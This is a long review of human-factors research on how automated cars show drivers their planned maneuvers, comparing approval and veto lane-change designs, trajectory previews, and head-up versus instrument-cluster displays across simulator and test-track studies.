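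Most of the people who intervened, or wanted to, had expected the car to overtake, so they would have learned little from an arrow announcing the maneuver. They were unsure what the car had detected and when it would go, so a message such as "Waiting for oncoming car" might have prevented more interventions than a drawn path. Muslim and colleagues didn't test such a message, though participants asked for more information about traffic on the screen.

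These interventions did no obvious harm. Participants generally moved across the road faster than the automation did, but their sideways acceleration stayed within the normal range for such low speeds. Ordinary drivers, who know less about how automation fails, might intervene more often or less often than these experts.

### Showing where the car will go

In *Basic study on future predicted position presentation method in automated driving system*, Kondo, Narumi and colleagues (2018) used a simulator consisting of a personal computer and a game steering wheel to test a preview that drew the car's future position onto the road ahead. They concluded that the preview made the car's plan easier to understand and reduced the number of unnecessary interventions.

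The result applies only loosely to an instrument cluster, because the drawing appeared on the road. Someone at a desk also feels no braking or swerving and can't get hurt, so they may have different reasons for intervening than a driver in a car. In the Delft experiment, which used a center screen, maneuver messages hardly changed the number of drivers who braked.

A driver may also understand the plan and reject it. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, studied how people respond when a car announces that it will bring itself to a safe stop. In two simulator experiments, the car was in the right lane of a three-lane highway with an obstacle ahead, and it could stop by itself either in its lane or on the hard shoulder.

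In the first experiment, about 64 percent of the 56 participants intervened in at least one of two such stops, although they had been told they didn't need to act. Nearly all of those who intervened steered left to pass the obstacle, and four collided with traffic in the next lane. Three of the four were in a group that had disabled pedals and had to overpower the steering wheel to change the car's direction. When asked why they had intervened, people said in 67 percent of their answers that they disagreed with the maneuver.

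In the second experiment, 36 participants saw the planned path and the obstacle marked on an augmented-reality head-up display. About 73 percent still intervened at least once, so seeing a sound plan did not stop people who preferred a different one. Everyone saw the path on every drive, so we can't tell whether more people would have intervened without it.

On one of the drives, the display also marked blocked lanes and recommended what to do. This didn't change how many people intervened, but it changed what they did. When there was traffic in the middle lane, 70 percent chose to pass on the left with the basic display, compared with 21 percent with the recommendation. More of those who saw the recommendation stopped on the hard shoulder instead. For a driver who is going to intervene anyway, advice about where not to steer may be more useful than a preview of the car's plan.

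Drivers seem less inclined to interrupt a sudden maneuver. *Human Factors of Driving Automation* describes a test-track experiment with 36 people in a real car that appeared to drive itself. The car braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane, and drivers generally looked at the box and did not intervene. This may be because a swerve takes only a moment, whereas Karakaya's participants heard an announcement and had several seconds to think of a plan they preferred.

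### Approval or veto

A preview can also prompt the driver for a decision. UNECE's rules for Level 2 cars distinguish lane changes that the driver confirms from those that the car starts by itself. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared four designs in a simulator at the University of Tsukuba, with 40 drivers aged 22 to 69. This separate study for the Japan Automobile Research Institute also used a Level 3 car.

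The car was traveling at 60 km/h on a two-lane highway when it reached a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h. Traffic in the other lane was still moving at 60 km/h. A 7-by-4-inch dashboard screen announced the jam with a sound. Each driver tried all four designs and could take control at any time.

| What the car did at the jam | Automatic lane changes | Manual lane changes | Stayed in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
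| Slowed down and made no suggestion | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Advised the driver to take over and pass | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Offered to pass if the driver pressed a button within 6 seconds (approval) | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Announced that it would pass in 6 seconds unless the driver pressed a button (veto) | 25 | 9 | 6 |

With the veto design, 15 of the 40 drivers pressed the button to stop the lane change. Twelve of them then took control, and nine moved into the other lane themselves. Most of the drivers who vetoed the lane change therefore did not object to passing the jam. They probably wanted to choose when to change lanes, which the approval design let them do without taking over.

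Nobody crashed, but some of the 15 vetoes may have been reasonable because the car left little room when changing lanes. The average time gap to a vehicle in the other lane during the lane change was 0.55 seconds with the veto design and 0.47 seconds with approval, compared with 1.12 seconds for drivers who received no suggestion. Muslim and colleagues cite a recommended gap of 3 seconds.

Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted and accepted the approval design more than the veto design. The average ratings point that way, but the differences between the two were not statistically significant. The results are clearer for the two designs that left passing to the driver. Drivers trusted both more than the veto design, and said they would rather use them in the real world than either design with automatic lane changes. Many people apparently didn't want to judge a lane change that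 the car was going to make.

Their behavior suggests a more favorable view of the approval design. Thirty-six of the 40 drivers accepted the car's offer, and they left the automation on longest with this design, for an average of 381 seconds, compared with 354 for veto and 278 when the car advised them to take over.

Drivers can press a button to approve a lane change without checking the traffic. Everyone who changed lanes manually first looked in the right mirror for at least two seconds (Japan drives on the left, so the passing lane is on the right). But 11 drivers approved an automatic lane change without looking in that mirror, and 6 let the car change lanes under the veto design without looking.

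### Looking past the van before deciding

Sometimes a driver can't judge the car's plan because something blocks the view. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) gave 27 people in a German simulator a way to look before deciding. Their Level 4 car, traveling at 100 km/h on a two-lane rural road, caught up with a van doing 70 km/h. The car offered to overtake but stayed behind the van if the driver ignored the offer.

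Before answering, drivers could use a function called Sneak Peek to shift the car sideways within its lane and see past the van. In half of the trials, they peeked with a slider on a 17-inch touchscreen in the center console and approved the overtake with an on-screen button. In the other half, they peeked by turning the steering wheel and approved with the turn signal.

Drivers peeked in 83.1 percent of trials and approved 97.7 percent of the overtakes. They peeked in 64 percent of trials when the van was on the right side of the lane, where it blocked less of the view, and in more than 90 percent when it was in the center or on the left. All 27 drivers said the function helped them decide.

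Pichen and colleagues list five of the overtakes as accidents in their results, but later describe them as cases in which an oncoming vehicle had to slow down or was hit. They consider such errors rare, but five in about 475 approved overtakes is roughly 1 in 95, a rate far too high for real roads. When the car relies on the driver to judge whether the road is clear, asking for approval can lead to crashes as well as prevent them.

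### What happens if the driver misses the message

UNECE's categories cover approval and veto. The table adds notice alone, and its middle columns apply when the driver has missed the message about a lane change.

| Type of preview | The plan is good | The plan is bad | How an attentive driver stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The car stays in its lane and loses time | The car stays in its lane | By doing nothing |
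| Veto | The car changes lanes | The car changes lanes | By pressing a button in time |
| Plain notice | The car changes lanes | The car changes lanes | By braking, steering or switching the automation off |

Requiring the driver's approval is the safest of the three for an optional lane change, because a driver who misses the message loses only a little time. This advantage disappears when staying in the lane is dangerous, as when the car has to brake for a stopped truck and can't wait for an answer.

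Drivers sometimes miss messages. In the Tsukuba experiment, four of the 40 people fell asleep during automated driving, even though the test drives lasted only about ten minutes.

A veto button should have one advantage over a plain notice, since it lets the driver refuse a lane change and leave the automation on. But only 3 of the 15 drivers who pressed it left the automation on. The other 12 took control, much as they might have after a plain notice.

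People may still find it more pleasant to be told what the car will do than to be asked for permission. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested 32 people in a Michigan simulator with a Level 4 car that responded to events such as an approaching police vehicle. On one drive, the car explained its next action aloud seven seconds beforehand. On another, it asked for permission. On a third, it explained its action afterward, and on the fourth, it said nothing.

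Trust ratings were highest when the car gave advance notice, and significantly higher than when it asked for permission. People also thought the car that asked was less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, the drives with notice and permission did not differ significantly. Nobody took over, because Du and colleagues had told participants not to. The experiment therefore can't show whether advance notice prevents interventions.

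### How long drivers need to cancel a maneuver

None of these experiments varied how long drivers had to cancel a maneuver, so the effect of lead time on the number of cancellations is unknown. They do give a rough idea of how long people take to decide.

Drivers in Tsukuba complained that six seconds was too short to decide about a lane change while faster vehicles were passing, even though the screen had announced the jam four seconds earlier. In the Sneak Peek experiment, drivers took an average of 6.9 seconds to approve an overtake with the steering wheel and turn signal, and 14.3 seconds with the touchscreen. Both averages are longer than six seconds, but they include time spent peeking, and passing a van against oncoming traffic is harder than changing lanes on a highway.

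While deciding, drivers looked at the oncoming road 97 percent of the time with the steering wheel controls but only 77 percent with the center touchscreen. Moving the controls to the steering wheel could therefore give drivers more time to check the traffic without making the preview appear earlier.

More time also gives drivers more chance to interrupt a good plan. In Karakaya's second experiment, the car kept driving for 6.5 seconds before it began its maneuver. Drivers who intervened did so after about four seconds on average, more than two seconds before the maneuver was due to begin. The same early reaction would have been useful if the plan had been bad.

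Another drawback of a long countdown is that traffic changes while it runs. In the Tsukuba experiment, vehicles in the passing lane were 40 km/h faster than the participant's car, so they gained about 67 meters on it in six seconds. A driver who checked the mirror when the countdown began might have seen a vehicle 67 meters back and not worried about it, but it would have been alongside by the end. Waiting until the last second to check would have left no time to press the button.

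Approval reduces this problem because the car can move as soon as the driver has checked the mirror and pressed the button. Lane changes began significantly sooner with approval than with the veto, because with the veto the car had to wait the full six seconds even if the driver was ready after two.

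## Do drivers catch a wrong planned path before the car follows it?

Drivers sometimes catch a wrong path in time, and keeping the path constantly visible seems to help. In a 2019 Toyota simulator study, 19 of 21 drivers who could always see the car's planned path avoided an object that the car had failed to detect. Of the 23 drivers whose display notified them only of path changes, 13 avoided it. But each driver faced only one such failure, and the researchers had told everyone to watch the traffic. On a real road, a wrong plan might come once in thousands of good ones. In other experiments, some drivers looked straight at a hazard and still let the car hit it.

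### Three kinds of error

How much a preview can help depends on what has gone wrong.

| Error | Example | What a preview can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly wrong path | The car plans to take an exit that it should pass | The error itself, possibly before the car turns |
| Plausible path, missed object | The car plans to go straight on, but a barrel is lying in its lane | The error, but only to a driver who has seen the barrel |
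| Correct path, badly executed | The car plans to follow a bend but slides wide on ice | Little or nothing, because the plan is right |

A driver who knows the route can spot a wrong exit from the display alone, but has to compare the planned path with the road to notice a barrel the car has failed to detect. On ice, the driver will probably feel the car slide before seeing any sign of it on a screen.

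A head-down display can make an obvious error look plausible. Suppose the car mistakes the old lane markings at roadworks for the current ones. An augmented-reality windshield would show the planned path running through the cones. If the cluster instead draws the path inside the lane the software has identified, the path will appear neatly between two white lines. The driver would then have to notice that the drawn lane doesn't match the road.

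### How Toyota's pointers exposed a missed object

Toyota staged the missed-object error in a simulator with a Lexus cabin inside a moving dome. Participants rode along 25 kilometers of urban expressway for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them to keep their hands off the wheel, watch the traffic constantly because the automation had limits, and take over if necessary. The participants were therefore supervising the car, as a Level 2 driver must.

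Half of the drivers saw trajectory pointers, which were three marks stacked above a drawing of the car's nose, with a white line on each side marking the lane edges. The marks showed the car's planned sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead. They formed a column when the car was going straight. When the car was about to move left, the top mark shifted left first.

The other half saw the same white lines, but an arrow appeared only when the planned path changed. It pointed from the car's current position in the lane to its new one. With both displays, a yellow triangle marked any object the car had detected, starting 8.2 seconds before the car would reach it.

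During the drive, the car overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object without help. It then came to an object it had not detected. No triangle or arrow appeared, and the pointers stayed in a straight column.

| | Pointers always visible (21 drivers) | Arrow for path changes only (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the object | 19 | 13 |
| Hit the object | 2 | 10 |
| Average time to collision when hands reached the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
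| Average time to collision when the driver overrode the steering | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

The differences in avoidance and in both timings were statistically significant.

The useful cue was that the pointers visibly did not go around the object. Drivers with the arrow display saw an empty lane, which could mean either that the car had nothing to avoid or that it had missed something. Both groups could have noticed the missing triangle, so it doesn't explain why one group did better.

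The timing suggests that many drivers didn't wait for the drawn path to reach the object. The top pointer showed the car's position three seconds ahead, so it couldn't reach the object until the time to collision fell to three seconds. On average, drivers who saw the pointers had their hands on the wheel a second before that. They had already watched the car avoid an object, so they may have known roughly when the column of pointers should start to bend and become suspicious when it stayed straight.

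The extra time may also have made takeovers calmer. With the pointers, drivers overrode the steering an average of 0.9 seconds after their hands reached the wheel, compared with 0.2 seconds with the arrow display. The two averages don't cover exactly the same people, but drivers with the arrow display seem to have grabbed the wheel and swerved in one movement.

Toyota's researchers suggest another possible reason for the result. Psychologists have found that people can feel responsible for an event they did not cause if they think of it just before it happens. A driver who always knows the car's next move might feel a little as if they were driving, and so keep watching the road. The researchers did not test whether the pointers produced this feeling.

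### What the Toyota result leaves open

All the participants came from within the company, and 41 of the 48 were men. Each met a single undetected object after about 20 minutes of automated driving. The researchers ask whether the benefit would last once drivers were used to the pointers.

The display also appeared head-up, on the projection screen in front of the driver. The drawing was simple enough for an instrument cluster, but these drivers could see it without looking down. The next section covers placement, including a Munich study of malfunctions.

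A more basic problem is that Toyota had no group without a preview, so we can't tell whether the pointers helped, the arrows did harm, or both. A driver who sees an arrow before every change of path could come to treat a blank display as a sign that the road is clear, much as drivers in the Toronto study waited for an alarm. Drivers with no display might have done better than the arrow group.

The sample was also small, so by a standard calculation the true difference in avoidance between the two displays could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 55 percentage points.

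The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver* (2024), makes the result sound larger and more certain than it is. It reports that the displays cut collisions by 56 to 90 percent, but these figures are the two avoidance rates, 13 of 23 and 19 of 21. They would be reductions in collisions only if every driver would have crashed without a display, which the study did not test.

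Two of 21 drivers (10 percent) crashed with the pointers, compared with 10 of 23 (43 percent) with the arrow display, so the crash rate was about 78 percent lower with the pointers.

Drivers got their hands on the wheel 4.02 seconds before impact with the pointers and 2.20 seconds before impact with the arrow display. The same summary describes drivers with pointers as 82.7 percent faster, but that figure compares the times left before impact, not reaction times. Measured from 8.2 seconds before impact, when a triangle would have marked a detected object, drivers took 4.2 seconds with the pointers and 6.0 seconds with the arrow display, so the pointers cut the time by about 30 percent.

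### Is a path better than no path?

Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied how a projected path affects drivers' responses to silent failures. According to Wang and colleagues, the path improved drivers' takeovers. *Walking the Line*, an earlier abstract from Jung's group at Kennesaw State University, outlines the comparison that Toyota left out, in which people in a simulator monitored an automated car with or without its planned route on an augmented-reality head-up display.

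The results of Wang and colleagues' own experiment are less encouraging. The 48 drivers described earlier saw boxes around detected objects, the planned path, both or neither. The path came with a shaded area showing the car's margin for braking and steering. Each driver practiced on one silent failure and then faced six more, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a construction zone straight ahead. During a failure, the path could run straight through the hazard, and the box around the hazard could be missing.

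Drivers took over in 186 (about 85 percent) of the 218 cases that Wang and colleagues list. The choice of display did not significantly affect this rate. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something hid the hazard at first.

Hidden hazards limit how much any preview can help. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked car, the planned path past the car looks fine until the pedestrian steps out, so the driver has to be wary of the parked car itself. Once the pedestrian appears, the path is clearly wrong, but looking at the display then uses up time the driver needs for braking.

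The success rate may also be too high. The simulator paused and counted a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The researchers did not test whether the driver would then have avoided the pedestrian. On average, drivers took over with only 1.1 seconds left. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 meters in that time, and it needs about 12 meters to stop even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s².

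Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. In their model, the planned path had an indirect benefit of 0.33 and a direct effect of −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect may be zero. For the boxes, the indirect benefit was 0.43 and the direct effect was close to zero. These estimates slightly favor the boxes, but they depend on drivers' ratings of their own awareness, which a successful takeover may have raised.

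The trust ratings are more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car about 16 points more than those who saw neither path nor boxes, and drivers who saw both trusted it about 21 points more. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings during a series of silent failures, so those who saw the path had just seen it lead into something the car would hit. They may have trusted the car more because they could see its mistakes coming, which would be reasonable. But if the path only made the car look competent, it could leave drivers less ready for the next failure.

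In this experiment, the boxes (a perception cue) improved self-rated awareness and the path (an intent cue) improved trust, but neither clearly led to more takeovers. With 12 drivers in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

This experiment, like Toyota's, took place in a simulator. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) criticizes research on these displays for relying too heavily on virtual environments.

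### A steering wheel that turns early

In *Looking Ahead* (2017), Johns, Mok and colleagues compared three versions of a steering wheel in a simulator at Stanford. The first turned one second before the car's road wheels did, so that drivers could feel the coming turn. The second turned in step with the car and showed the coming turn as a moving pattern of lights around the rim. The third gave no preview. Each of the sixty drivers used one version and was told to keep their hands either on or off the wheel.

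Near the end of a 15-minute course, the car failed to detect the lane markings and followed another vehicle onto an exit ramp. The researchers had told drivers to stay on the highway, and an audio message repeated this 12 seconds before the exit, so anyone who had listened could see that the path was wrong.

Only 6 of the 60 drivers let the car take the exit. Among those who reacted to the turn, drivers whose steering wheel turned early as a preview switched off the automation an average of 1.12 seconds after the road wheels began to turn, compared with 1.61 seconds for drivers without a preview. They also strayed less, with the center of the car still 0.79 meters inside the lane boundary at its farthest point, compared with 0.29 meters without a preview.

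A full second of notice made drivers react only about half a second earlier. They reacted 2.12 seconds after the steering wheel began to move, so they used some of the notice to detect the movement or decide what it meant. Johns and colleagues had found in their own trials that the wheel turns very little in a lane change at highway speed, and that people with their hands off the wheel can easily miss it. Designers can't count on each extra second of lead time to make drivers react a full second earlier.

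The lights did not significantly improve reactions. Johns and colleagues suspect that drivers already connect the movement of a steering wheel with the movement of the car, but need longer to learn a pattern of lights. A drawing on the cluster is more like the lights than the moving wheel, so the wheel's better result may not carry over to a screen.

A drawing avoids one problem with the moving steering wheel. When a driver grabs a steering wheel that has turned ahead of the car, the road wheels are pointing in a different direction and have to catch up suddenly. This caused no measurable trouble at the exit, where the two angles were close, but it could in a tight bend.

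Johns and colleagues also recorded interventions when the car was behaving correctly. Before the exit, the car changed lanes twice, followed a curve and braked for a driver who cut in. Sixteen of the 60 people intervened at least once during these maneuvers.

### Wrong paths in photographs

Swain and colleagues tested whether people can tell a good path from a bad one. They showed 394 drivers in Australia six photographs of traffic, each with a planned path drawn on the road as if by a head-up display. A green path meant that the car would accelerate or keep its speed, yellow that it would cruise, and red that it would brake. Some paths were safe and others led to a crash. For each photograph, the drivers were asked whether a human needed to intervene.

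They answered correctly 87 percent of the time. Their trust was also higher when the planned path was safe, as it should be, averaging 5.46 out of 7 for safe paths and 2.24 for unsafe ones.

The experiment shows that people can read a planned path, but every photograph included one, so nobody knows how many people would have answered correctly without it. Someone who sees a pedestrian in front of a moving car may think intervention is necessary whatever the display shows.

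Swain and colleagues also helped participants by explaining the colors, showing an example of a safe path and an unsafe one, and requiring correct answers to two practice questions before the test. During the test, the photograph stayed on the screen until participants answered. They took an average of 4.8 seconds when the path was unsafe, including the time to move the cursor and click. A car at 100 km/h travels about 130 meters in that time.

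The 87 percent figure combines answers about good and bad plans. Swain and colleagues report that people made more mistakes when the path was unsafe, so the figure probably overstates how well they caught bad plans. It is also based on 3,151 answers, but 394 people answering six questions each would give only 2,364. The extra answers may come from people whom the researchers excluded elsewhere.

In half of the experimental conditions, blue boxes marked the road users that the car had recognized. The boxes did not significantly affect accuracy, speed or trust. They were the same for safe and unsafe paths, so they couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. Leaving out the box around one pedestrian might have been more informative, and Swain and colleagues suggest testing that next.

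They describe their cars as Level 3 but say the driver must actively supervise. Level 3 doesn't require constant monitoring, as Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson point out in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025), so the result is more relevant to Level 2.

### Why 87 percent is not enough

An accuracy of 87 percent sounds high, but its value depends on how often the car is wrong. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is wrong, and that drivers judge both good and bad plans with 87 percent accuracy. Over 100,000 plans, they would make these decisions:

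| | Number of plans | Driver intervenes | Driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| Good plans | 99,900 | 12,987 | 86,913 |

Drivers would catch 87 errors but would also interrupt about 13,000 good plans, so only 1 intervention in 150 would be necessary. A driver who judged 50 plans on the way to work would wrongly interrupt six or seven of them.

After a few days of needless braking, most people would wait for stronger evidence before stepping in, and so miss more of the wrong plans. Suppose they interrupted only 1 good plan in 1,000 but caught only half of the wrong ones. Needless interventions would fall to about 100, but 50 wrong plans would go ahead instead of 13.

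These numbers are hypothetical, and misjudging a photograph isn't the same as braking unnecessarily. But the arithmetic applies to any preview that depends on the driver's judgment. If drivers still caught 87 errors, they could misjudge only about 1 good plan in 1,150 for at least half of their interventions to be necessary. An experiment in which wrong plans are common can't show whether people can be that accurate.

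Rare errors are also harder to watch for. Swain and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which 22 people monitored an automated car and watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections. Over 40 minutes, their detection rate fell by more than 30 percent and their reactions slowed.

### Seeing the hazard and doing nothing

A driver can notice a hazard and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which their own car would hit unless they intervened.

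Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders from the car had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers, but neither measure prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

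Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined how 76 drivers responded on a test track. The drivers who crashed all had high trust in the automation. They were later at every step of their response, and some never touched the wheel.

These findings suggest that a preview could help a driver who wrongly expects the car to steer around an object, by showing a path that runs straight into it. Toyota's pointers may have worked for this reason. However, the path could also raise trust, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the drivers who crashed on the track all had high trust. Drivers who don't react to a stationary car in their lane may also fail to react to a line on a screen.

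In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, people responded to hazards later and with less time to collision when they were supervising the car than when they were driving it. Most of them had acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually. A preview therefore has to make up for this delay before it makes supervised driving safer than manual driving.

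### When the plan is right but the car doesn't follow it

The planned path can follow the road perfectly even if the steering responds too weakly in a bend. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Toyota nor Swain and colleagues tested control faults of this kind.

The preview may even hide the problem. The software keeps replanning from the car's current position, so the drawn path always starts at the car's nose. If the car has drifted half a meter to the right, the new path curves gently back toward the middle of the lane, which looks like an ordinary correction on a small screen. A driver could see the fault only by noticing that the car never completes the correction.

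Drivers usually have to detect a wrong path from the road and the feel of the car. In a simulator study of steering failures, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times and corrections depended on how severe the failure was. The 20 participants rarely let the car leave the road, but a demanding listening task slowed their reactions.

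A slow drift is easy to miss when the driver is busy. DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle-inspection company, describes a test in which an automated car gradually moved into the oncoming lane without a warning while participants did another task. None took control safely and in time, and most did not recognize the drift as dangerous.

Whether a preview could have helped them depends on why the car drifted. If the software had planned a path into the oncoming lane, a driver who looked up from the other task could have seen it on a display. If the plan was correct but the car didn't steer along it, the display would have shown a path in the proper lane, which could have reassured a driver who glanced at it.

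## Does a preview work as well below the windshield as on it?

A silent preview probably works less well on an instrument cluster or center screen than on the windshield, because a driver who is supervising the car properly will usually be looking at the road when the preview appears. The size of the disadvantage is unknown, because the most relevant driving experiments compare whole displays and can't separate the effect of a preview's position from that of its design.

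### What a look down costs

Suppose an arrow lights up on the cluster as the car is about to pull out to pass a truck. The driver has to look down, read the arrow, look up, find the gap the car is heading for and judge whether it is clear. If reading takes one second and finding the gap takes another half second, a car at 100 km/h travels 42 meters before the driver can start to judge. In that time, a car approaching 40 km/h faster in the left lane gets 17 meters closer.

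A driver can easily match an arrow on the cluster to the road when there is only one lane to the left. A curved path between a parked van and a cyclist is harder to match, because the driver has to judge from a small drawing how much room the car will leave on each side. An augmented-reality head-up display removes most of this work by showing the path over the road the car will take.

Vezzani and colleagues note that drivers using a conventional head-up display still have to align its graphics mentally with the scene outside, which can distract them. Drivers using a cluster have to do this and also look down.

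### How many previews the driver sees in time

Suppose a silent preview appears three seconds before each maneuver, and the driver checks the screen every ten seconds. The driver would see about 30 percent of previews before the car moves. Because a check can come at any point in the three seconds, these previews would give an average of 1.5 seconds of warning.

Some of these previews still come too late to be useful. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a driver needs two seconds to read the arrow, check the mirror and stop the maneuver.

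| Lead time | Previews seen before the maneuver | Average time left | Previews seen with at least 2 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 30% | 1.5 s | 10% |
| 6 s | 60% | 3 s | 40% |
| 10 s | 100% | 5 s | 80% |

The example assumes that the driver checks at regular intervals, regardless of traffic. Random checks make little difference. If they still average one every ten seconds, the driver sees 26 percent of three-second previews, with 1.6 seconds left on average.

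More importantly, real drivers choose when to look. A driver closing in on a slow truck may expect a lane change and check the cluster more often, but in dense traffic the same driver may not dare to look down. The example also assumes that the driver understands the preview immediately and never notices it out of the corner of an eye.

A sound makes the driver much more likely to see the preview. If it plays when the arrow appears and the driver takes one second to look down, the driver sees the preview with two seconds left. A driver who missed one sound in ten would still see about 93 percent of previews, because routine checks would catch some of the rest. With a spoken message, like those in the Delft experiment, the driver doesn't need to look down, but the message takes time to play.

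Even if the screen always shows the planned path, the driver may not look at it in time. If the path extends three seconds ahead, it reaches a barrel the car hasn't detected only three seconds before the car does. A driver who checks the screen every ten seconds has a 30 percent chance of looking during those three seconds.

### How often drivers look, and at what

In *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI*, Ulahannan, Thompson and colleagues (2021) recorded where 27 people looked while supervising a simulated Level 2 car. None had used an automated car before. They took three drives a day for three days, while a tablet beside the steering wheel showed nine kinds of information as icons or text.

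Two of the nine were close to a maneuver preview. One was a text explaining the car's actions, such as merging onto a motorway, and the other was a navigation icon that included the next maneuver. The rest covered things like the battery, road signs, detected hazards and whether the automation was on.

Participants looked at the tablet 3.45 percent of the time, or about two seconds per minute. In ordinary driving before a warning or handover, they averaged 2.35 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute on the action text and 2.14 on the navigation icon.

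That is one fixation every 26 to 28 seconds. If drivers spaced their fixations evenly, they would see 11 or 12 percent of three-second previews shown in either place. This is a rough estimate, since several fixations can belong to one look, and drivers may look when an icon changes.

As people gained experience, their average fixations on the automation indicator fell from 16.7 on the first day to 8.6 on the third, and those on road signs fell from 17.2 to 9.2. Fixations on the battery and energy displays also fell significantly after the first day.

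Fixations on the action text fell less, from 13.9 on the first day to 12.4 on the third. Fixations on the navigation icon fell from 12.1 to 9.4, but this change was not statistically significant. People may therefore keep reading about the car's actions after they stop checking whether the automation is on. Three days is short compared with how long people own a car, though, and the counts don't show whether people looked before or after a maneuver.

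People looked at the action text far more often when the information required them to prepare. Fixations on it rose from 2.35 to 22 per minute after a warning that they would have to take over in two minutes. An everyday lane-change arrow would probably not hold their attention as much.

### What the windshield reveals and what it hides

*Perceptual and Safety Aspects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Cars* (Hansols, Hermann and Brunnström, 2025) describes a test of navigation graphics in which 15 people drove a Volvo manually on public roads. Augmented-reality graphics appeared eight meters ahead on the way out, and conventional graphics appeared two meters ahead and lower in the driver's view on the way back.

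All 15 drivers looked down more often with the conventional graphics. Some of this difference was inevitable because the researchers counted looks at either the cluster or the lower image, and the conventional instructions were in the lower image. Drivers also said the lower instructions were easier to miss because they were smaller, which would be a problem on a cluster too.

Drivers said the augmented-reality graphics appeared too late even in the higher position, especially before roundabouts and lane changes at intersections. The trial was also limited because everyone used the augmented-reality graphics first and four participants had already been involved in the project.

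Graphics on the windshield can also hide the road. Vezzani and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers interpreted pedestrians' movements correctly almost three times as often with virtual shadows at the pedestrians' feet as with boxes around them. The boxes also risked covering part of the view. A wide ribbon along the planned path could similarly hide debris in the lane.

Drivers can also look straight at something and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews evidence of this from aviation. In a NASA experiment, pilots took longer to respond to an aircraft entering their runway with a head-up display than with instruments below the windshield. Two of the eight pilots never noticed the aircraft.

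The two NASA displays had different formats, so Wickens and Long repeated the comparison in a flight simulator with identical symbols in both positions. Pilots were again slower to respond to the unexpected aircraft when the symbols were head-up. A silent failure is similar because the driver has to notice a rare hazard while the display looks normal.

Symbols that overlie real objects, such as the outline of a runway, seem to reduce the problem. A drawn tunnel that marks the flight path seems to make it worse, because it attracts attention and corresponds to nothing outside. A planned path drawn on the road partly resembles both, because it follows a real lane but doesn't itself correspond to a real object. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard caution against applying the aviation results directly to driving, where the scene is busier and the graphics are often different.

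Windshield displays on sale are also more limited than those in many experiments. According to Vezzani and colleagues, most cover no more than about 20 degrees of the driver's view, and fully aligned graphics are still uncommon in mass-produced cars. A 20-degree image centered straight ahead extends only 3.5 meters to either side at a distance of 20 meters. A path that turns into a side street would soon leave the image, but a cluster can show the whole turn.

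Poor alignment can also make the path misleading. Mercedes-Benz warns S-Class drivers that the added graphics may be imprecisely positioned and are no substitute for watching the traffic. A path that appears half a meter too far left could make a driver misjudge whether a pass is safe. A small drawing on the cluster is less precise, but drivers are less likely to use it to judge such small distances.

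### Malfunctions in the Munich simulator

Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2022), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, tested whether such a display helps when partial automation malfunctions. At the Technical University of Munich, 52 people supervised a simulated car in a city. Each experienced one steering malfunction and one speed malfunction, in varying order. One group had the display, and the other had what the researchers called a baseline.

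Drivers with the augmented-reality display took over significantly faster and crashed less often. They also trusted the car more and rated the display more usable, though mental workload did not differ. Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeover quality was the same with both displays. Crashes were common in both groups, and the researchers concluded that such cars need a fallback for when the driver doesn't respond in time.

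The meaning of this result depends on whether the baseline instrument cluster showed the car's plan, which the study's abstract does not specify. Both groups evidently had a cluster, since the researchers compared how much each group looked at it. The abstract also describes the augmented-reality content only as "driving-related information", which may or may not have included a planned path.

If both groups saw the same plan, the faster takeovers are good evidence for putting it on the windshield. But if the baseline showed only whether the automation was on, the augmented reality group may have done better because it had more information. The result therefore supports augmented reality as an aid during malfunctions, but it does not show that a preview works better on the windshield than on the cluster.

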